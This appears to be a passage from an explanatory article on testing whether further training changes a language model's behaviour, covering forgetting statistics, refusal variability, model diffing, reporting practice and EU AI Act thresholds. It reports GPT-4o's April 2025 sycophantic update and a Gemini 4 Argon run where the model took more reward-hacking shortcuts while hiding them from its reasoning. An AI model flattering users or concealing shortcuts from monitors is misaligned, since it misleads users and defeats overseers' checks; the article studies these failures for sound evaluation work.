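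Harmon and colleagues call the gains "backward transfer", a term with an older meaning in research on models that learn tasks in sequence. David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato defined it in 2017 as the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks, measured from the end of each task's training to the end of the whole sequence. That average is negative when losses outweigh gains, and a ten-point gain on one task cancels a ten-point loss on another. The question-level gain can't be negative because it leaves out the losses.

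### Losses in about 30 models

Harmon and colleagues compared about 30 models with the checkpoints they started from, using 12 benchmarks. The table shows the range across models as a percentage of all questions, corrected for chance.

| Further training | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
| Continued pretraining on mathematics (one model) | 12.9 | 6.3 |
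| Instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0 | 7.4–11.4 |
| Reasoning training of pretrained-only models | 5.4–21.4 | 6.7–15.4 |
| Reasoning training of assistants, little data | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| Reasoning training, mostly of assistants, much data | 1.3–28.8 | 1.4–9.7 |

Most losses were low to moderate, and larger models generally lost less. After instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder lost 13.0% at 3 billion weights and 8.4% at 32 billion. Losses were larger in two subject groups, reaching 25.3% in "culture" and 23.4% in "knowledge" after instruction tuning. The same training improved mathematics by 14% to 22%.

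The group names are broader than the tasks in them. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films, while "knowledge" includes counting objects. Harmon and colleagues also grouped some tests because their trends were similar, which makes the differences between groups look sharper than if they had chosen the groups in advance.

The prompts also differed. Assistants were instructed to reason step by step, while pretrained-only models received a few worked examples, which on MMLU contained no reasoning. The mathematics group draws heavily on MMLU, so some of its gains may come from the reasoning rather than the training. In a separate check, Harmon and colleagues gave models specialised in code the same prompt as the assistants. The code models' forgetting then looked much worse, largely because they embedded their answers in code. A question-level count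 therefore still can't distinguish a lost ability from one that the prompt fails to elicit.

The patterns after SFT and RL were similar, whereas RL did better in the controlled comparisons. Released models differ in their data and starting points as well as their training method, so comparing them is a poor test of SFT against RL. Averaging old and new weights didn't reliably help. It slightly improved OpenThinker-7B but left the related OpenThinker3-7B repeating words, usually without giving an answer.

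### Telling a change from noise

One model in the study, INTELLECT-2, seems to have changed very little in training. It lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%, which gives a rough idea of how many answers change when training barely alters a model.

Refusals can vary much more. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four assistants with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each assistant answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, which control how much chance enters the choice of words. An automated judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. For each assistant, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. Even at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token, 5% to 12% did. Likely causes are small numerical differences in the hardware and a judge that sometimes labelled identical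 replies differently.

The number of replies a test needs depends on the temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority label from five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one reply per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at high ones.

Many changes in individual responses cancel out in an overall refusal rate but add up in a question-by-question count. Even with no training in between, a model that refuses a particular request 80% of the time has a 16% chance of refusing it in one run and not refusing it in the next.

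Training also adds randomness. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless instruction datasets, five times each with different seeds. They tested the models on 440 unsafe requests after every pass through the data. Both models fulfilled more of the requests after training on either dataset, but the size of the increase varied. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, one copy of Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests and another 82%. Someone comparing two safety methods with one run each could easily mistake a gap like that for a real difference between the methods.

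Fraser and colleagues describe both initial models as instruction-tuned but link to the pretrained-only versions, so it is also unclear how much safety training the models started with.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the safety benchmark and the evaluator. Prompt wording can have an even larger effect, as it did on Pythia 12B's refusals. It is therefore better to test several wordings and report the results for each.

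A confidence interval shows how much of a difference could come from the choice of questions. If *b* questions out of *n* are newly wrong and *c* are newly right, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy is approximately

$$\frac{c-b}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With 70 answers newly wrong and 50 newly right out of 1,000, the change is −2.0 points, with an interval from −4.1 to +0.1. Because the interval includes zero, this test alone doesn't establish that the model got worse. Using the same questions both times gives a margin of 2.1 points, compared with 3.6 for two separate sets of 1,000. The interval doesn't include variation between training runs, which a developer can measure only by training more than once.

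### What each kind of test misses

Multiple-choice tests can miss a collapse in writing ability. Janus-Pro's MMLU score stayed flat while it lost the ability to continue an English sentence. These scores also have less room to fall than they appear to, because some correct answers are guesses. Janus-Pro answers about half of the MMLU questions correctly, but Colasurdo and colleagues estimate that it answers only 32.3% correctly without guessing.

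MAUVE examines free writing. It converts each text to a vector, groups similar vectors and compares how two collections are spread across the groups. This can reveal a change in topic or style, but it doesn't check whether the text is true, and a rare harmful reply hardly affects the result. Writing can also score low without being worse. The medical version of Janus-Pro wrote very differently from the initial model, yet its English was no further from human writing than the initial model's.

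Output divergence is more sensitive than comparing answers, because it detects shifts in probabilities before any answer changes. KL divergence is better at detecting lost habits when the initial model is the first argument, and new habits when the new model is. In either order, it covers only the chosen prompts and doesn't show whether a change is an improvement or a loss.

Counting refusals can give a wrong measure of harm. When Fraser and colleagues asked for insults to use at a family dinner, one fine-tuned Llama replied with a bland sentence about the economy, and another fine-tuned model wrote a list of abuse. The benchmark's evaluator counted both replies as fulfilling the request. A text-only safety test is also weak evidence of how a model responds to harmful requests that come with pictures.

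The size of the weight change is the least reliable indicator of behaviour. Janus-Pro was taught Welsh, then anime style, then medicine. Its weights had changed by 2.76% when its English collapsed and by 3.33% when its English had recovered. The measure is still useful for checking that training had an effect.

### Comparing the insides of two models

The behavioural tests all depend on someone choosing the right prompts. "Model diffing" instead compares the activations of two models, the vectors their layers compute as they process text, to find what training changed. These vectors are hard to interpret directly, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. A feature is a direction in the model's internal space that ideally has one meaning, such as "to the left of".

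In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) compared three language models with versions that had learned to take in images. They started with a dictionary for each language model and continued training it on the vision-language version's activations for 50,000 questions about pictures, using only the activations at text positions. In an earlier study of one of these models, *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) had found that the dictionary left 0.5% of the variation unexplained at text positions, compared with 3.7% at image positions.

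Each feature kept its place in the dictionary, so the researchers could measure how far its direction had turned. They called a feature "adapted" if it was among the quarter that had turned most and also responded to questions that included pictures. About 5% of features met both conditions in LLaVA-MORE, 13% in InternVL3.5 and 20% in PaliGemma 2. The researchers chose the cutoff of a quarter themselves, so these percentages don't measure how much of each model changed.

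They then looked for adapted features that responded to spatial questions and removed them one at a time. If **v** is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1, removing it means replacing each internal vector **y** at the text positions with

$$\mathbf{y} - (\mathbf{y}\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}$$

Removing the features with the largest effects lowered accuracy on spatial questions by an average of 10.1 points in LLaVA-MORE, 12.3 in PaliGemma 2 and 14.6 in InternVL3.5. Accuracy on general picture questions changed by at most 1.5 points. Removing random features from PaliGemma 2 lowered its spatial accuracy by 0.5 points. This is good evidence that the features matter for spatial questions. However, the drop is inflated because the researchers tested each feature on questions chosen from the examples that activated it most.

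The experiment located a new ability and didn't test the model on plain text. Researchers looking for losses would start with features the initial model used, for example to refuse requests, and check whether they still respond and still affect the output. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found such features by comparing the pretrained-only Gemma 2 2B with its assistant version. Some responded to requests for harmful instructions and others to stereotypes.

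The same study shows how diffing can mislead. The standard method, a crosscoder, trains one dictionary on both models. It labelled 3,176 features as unique to the assistant, but most of them were also present in the pretrained-only model. An improved version largely avoided this error, but transferring everything its dictionary captured closed only 59% of the gap between the two models' outputs.

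Diffing also works best after narrow training. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, averaged the difference in activations before and after fine-tuning over the first few tokens of unrelated web text. An AI agent given an analysis of those differences identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat with the models. The traces faded when the training data included unrelated text, and broad chat training left few or none. Teaching a model to produce images usually involves broad data, so finding no trace would be weak evidence that nothing changed.

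If unification also changes the architecture, the features of the original and unified models may no longer correspond. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) addresses this by training a shared dictionary on paired activations from models with different architectures, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

### A test plan for a text model that learns to draw

Suppose a developer trains a 7-billion-weight text assistant to produce images. The developer should keep the exact initial checkpoint and save another after each training stage. It is also worth training a second copy of the initial model on the same new text, without the images, for the same number of passes.

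The same tests then go to every checkpoint, with identical prompts and settings:

| Test | Material | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 2,400 multiple-choice questions | Questions newly wrong and newly right |
| Written answers | 500 tasks each in mathematics, code and following instructions | Correctness, and separately whether the format was right |
| Predicting text | Unseen English, code and other languages the model knew | Perplexity for each |
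| Free writing | 1,000 openings for the model to continue | MAUVE against the initial model, and a sample for people to read |
| Refusals | 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones that look suspicious, five replies each | Both refusal rates, and how harmful the other replies are |
| Output divergence | A fixed sample of all these prompts | KL divergence in both orders |

The number of knowledge questions comes from the worked example. If 12% of answers change and the true fall is 2 points, a test needs about 2,350 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

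Before training begins, the developer runs the initial model with five different seeds and at least three wordings of each prompt to see how much the results vary on their own. Trying the tests on a model with a known change also helps. Colasurdo and colleagues did this for a measure of distance between sets of images, which gave 0.0187 for a model with a visibly altered style and about 0.0018 for models trained only on text, so they knew what a small value meant. The developer should also train the unified model with three seeds. If that costs too much, repeating only the last stage gives a partial estimate of the variation.

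The developer also needs to decide in advance how large a loss matters. With a limit of 1 point on the knowledge test, the developer can conclude that the model has lost knowledge if the whole interval lies below −1, and that it has retained its knowledge if the whole interval lies above −1. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the developer needs more questions or more training runs. For refusals, the developer needs to set limits on both increases and decreases.

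If a score falls, the next step is to check whether the ability is still there by testing both the old and new models with clearer instructions, a few worked examples and a different answer format. If none of these restores the score, model diffing can help locate what changed.

Harmful drawing requests need their own test, which will have no earlier score to compare against. The developer should repeat the whole plan after any later fine-tuning, since Janus-Pro passed its tests after one fine-tuning run and collapsed after the second.

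## Reporting changes to users and regulators

People who build on a model rarely have the earlier checkpoint, the test prompts or the budget to repeat its developer's tests, so they depend on what the developer publishes. Often the developer publishes one sentence saying the new model is on par with the old one. That claim can hold for an average score but not for refusals. It can also hold for the base model but not for the assistant, as with Qwen3-Omni.

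### What a claim of "no degradation" needs

Suppose the developer who taught a text assistant to draw now publishes the results. The table lists what the report should contain, and the figures in the table are invented.

| Contents | Example | What a reader can judge with it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact initial checkpoint | The 7-billion-weight assistant, with its version and date | Whether the model had refusals to lose |
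| What users will run | The final weights, the standing instructions and any separate filters | Whether the tests describe the product |
| Tests of old behaviour | 2,400 knowledge questions, with prompts and settings | Whether the tests could have found a loss |
| Losses and gains, counted separately | 168 answers newly wrong, 120 newly right | Whether gains hide losses |
| Uncertainty | −2.0 points, with a 95% interval from −3.4 to −0.6 | Whether the change could be chance |
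| What nobody tested | Welsh, long conversations, harmful requests with pictures | Where there is no evidence either way |

In this example the model got worse, because the whole interval is below zero.

On a much smaller test of 100 questions, with 7 newly wrong and 5 newly right, the same 2-point fall would have a confidence interval from −8.8 to +4.8 points, so the developer could truthfully report no significant change. Without the interval, a reader can't tell whether the model kept its abilities or the test was too small to detect a loss.

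The report should also list every test the developer ran. If a developer runs 20 independent tests on a model that hasn't changed, there is a 40% chance that at least one shows a significant fall. A single bad result therefore proves little, but readers need to know how many tests were run to judge it. Without the full list, a developer could also publish only the good results.

The timing of a report also matters. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, April 2025) describes a safety report that came out weeks after the model and that a governance expert called "meager". Google may also update its model cards with new evaluations when it revises a model, according to its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Users can compare the versions only if the earlier card stays available.

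### Three reports on unified models

BAGEL (Deng and colleagues), Janus-Pro (Chen and colleagues) and Show-o2 (Xie, Yang and Shou, 2025) all started from language models. Their technical reports describe extensive tests of image understanding and generation, but contain much less about what happened to the original models' behaviour.

| Model | Starting point as named | Plain text in training | Text-only tests against the start | Safety tests against the start |
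|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | Qwen2.5 | 5% of the mixture in the main stages | None among the listed benchmarks | None among the listed benchmarks |
| Janus-Pro | DeepSeek-LLM, 1.5B and 7B | 30% in the main stage, 10% in fine-tuning | None | None |
| Show-o2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None listed separately | None | None |

Only the Show-o2 report states whether the starting model had already learned to act as an assistant, and it also makes the strongest claim about retention. Xie and colleagues warn that a language model can lose knowledge when it learns to generate images without a large text corpus, which is expensive to collect. They write that their two-stage recipe avoids this problem. The first stage trains only the new components, so the language model's handling of plain text can't change. It can change in the second stage, which also trains the language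 model, using 9 million examples of image understanding and 16 million of image generation.

The Show-o2 paper reports no text-only test after that stage. In Peng and colleagues' later tests, Show-o2 scored far lower on MMLU than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Some of that gap may come from the way Show-o2 formats its answers, but the training recipe alone is not enough evidence that the model retained its language knowledge.

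Deng and colleagues included plain text in BAGEL's training data to maintain the language ability of the model they started from. They also saved checkpoints throughout training and scored each one on image understanding, generation and editing. Running a text benchmark on the same checkpoints would have shown whether 5% plain text was enough.

Chen and colleagues give low image resolution and a lack of fine detail in its pictures as the limitations of Janus-Pro. Xie and colleagues mention that people could use Show-o2 to create false information or fake profiles, but they don't measure how it responds to such requests. NAVER's January 2026 report on HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni gives text scores, but no comparison with the model's own text-only checkpoint.

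Evidence that the three models had lost or retained behaviour therefore had to come from outsiders, who weren't always sure which checkpoint to use as the baseline. None of this shows that the models lost anything.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can also update a model already in use without changing its name. OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a now obsolete model, in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. One update, which reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

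OpenAI published two accounts of the sycophancy in GPT‑4o. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The software developer Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

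Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet none of its pre-release tests measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users.

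The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to please people would therefore do well in the trial. The expert testers were a more independent check, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

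By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. A report should therefore cover the system prompt as well as the weights, since either can change what users see.

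OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches over issues such as deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when it can't measure them precisely. It planned to let some users try new versions early and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had said too little. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

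Neither post gives sycophancy measurements from before and after the update, or the results of removing one change at a time. Outsiders therefore can't tell how large the shift was. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

### Google's accidental penalty

Google disclosed an unintended change in October 2026 and published measurements, although the affected model never became a product. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalised a model for earning the reward through shortcuts instead of doing the task properly. By accident, the penalty also applied to the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

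Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If shortcuts rose in line with those signs, the shortcuts the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled and the ones it did mention fell by only about 10%. Anyone who checked the model only by searching its reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse.

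Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. The model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Unlike OpenAI's posts, this disclosure includes before-and-after figures and a comparison run. But the run was small and, according to Google, "not part of any production model". The disclosure describes a training mistake that other developers can avoid, but not how Gemini 4 Argon differs from the model users had before. It also appears more than 90 pages into the report, where few users are likely to look.

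### Who must document a modified model in Europe

OpenAI and Google chose what to disclose in these cases. In the European Union, the AI Act also requires some documentation. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (European Commission, 2025) and places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the market under its own name. As a rough guide, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can produce language or turn text into images or video.

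The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out providers' duties as they stood in April 2026. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. They must keep both up to date for as long as the model is in use. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the FAQ gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the Commission, including fines. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Providers can show compliance by following the Commission's Code of Practice or by another adequate means.

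A company that modifies someone else's model may become a provider too. The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. The Commission uses computation as an indicator of such a change:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

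where *C* is the computation used for training. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the law firm Freshfields explains, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The Commission presumes systemic risk, roughly the potential for large-scale harm, in models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

A company that crosses the threshold has to document only the changes it made and the new training data. The FAQ's summary of this duty doesn't include testing the model before and after the changes. Providers of freely licensed open models may not need to produce the technical documents if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information, and the model poses no systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

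The threshold doesn't apply when a developer further trains its own model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, the guidelines treat all such training as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computation it takes. An update like the one to GPT-4o would therefore not count as a new model, though the provider would still have to keep its documentation up to date.

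The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them and says each case needs its own assessment.

### Whether computation tracks behaviour

BAGEL shows how the threshold works in practice. Its training processed about 5.2 trillion tokens, with 7 billion weights active for each. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active weight per token, which gives

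$$6 \times (7\times10^{9}) \times (5.2\times10^{12}) \approx 2.2\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is more than six times the fallback threshold of a third of 10²³. If the original figure is known, the answer can be different. The initial language model has about as many weights as BAGEL uses for each token, so BAGEL's training exceeds a third of the original only if the original model learned from fewer than about 15.5 trillion tokens. The same modification could therefore fall on either side of the line, depending on what its developer knows about the original. (This is only arithmetic. BAGEL came out before the duties began, and an open model may be exempt from some of them.)

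The threshold doesn't closely track new abilities either. Deng and colleagues found that BAGEL reached 85% of its best image-generation score after 0.68 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the full run. A developer who stopped there would have a model that generates images fairly well, but the training would exceed a third of the original only if the initial model had been trained on fewer than about 2 trillion tokens. BAGEL needed 3.61 trillion tokens to reach 85% of its best score on editing tasks that require complex reasoning, so training that adds such skills is more likely to exceed a high threshold.

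The amount of computation a change takes is even less reliable as a guide to its effect on refusals and other dispositions. Training on a hundred harmless examples undid most of Llama-3.1-8B's safe responses, and a small adapter left Janus-Pro unable to write English. Both changes took a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the original models. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from GPT-4o, writing that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. Conversely, Qwen3-Omni's base model learned from a large amount of image and sound data with no measurable loss on text.

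There are still good reasons to use computation: a company can estimate it before training begins, nobody has to agree on a benchmark, and most small developers can tell at once that the duties don't apply to them. European Commission officials intended the high threshold to spare most of those who fine-tune models. Computation works for deciding who is responsible for a heavily modified model, but it can't show whether a lightly modified one still refuses harmful requests.

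A rule about behaviour could supplement the threshold by requiring anyone who releases a modified model to publish its results on a fixed public set of tests from before and after the change, however much training the change involved. The test plan for the assistant that learned to draw needs about 10,000 replies from each checkpoint, which a small company could afford. The tests would be hard to choose, because developers might train their models to pass them and a fixed set covers only problems that someone has thought of. The drawing assistant's plan, for example, has no test for flattery, so it would have missed the problem with GPT-4o.
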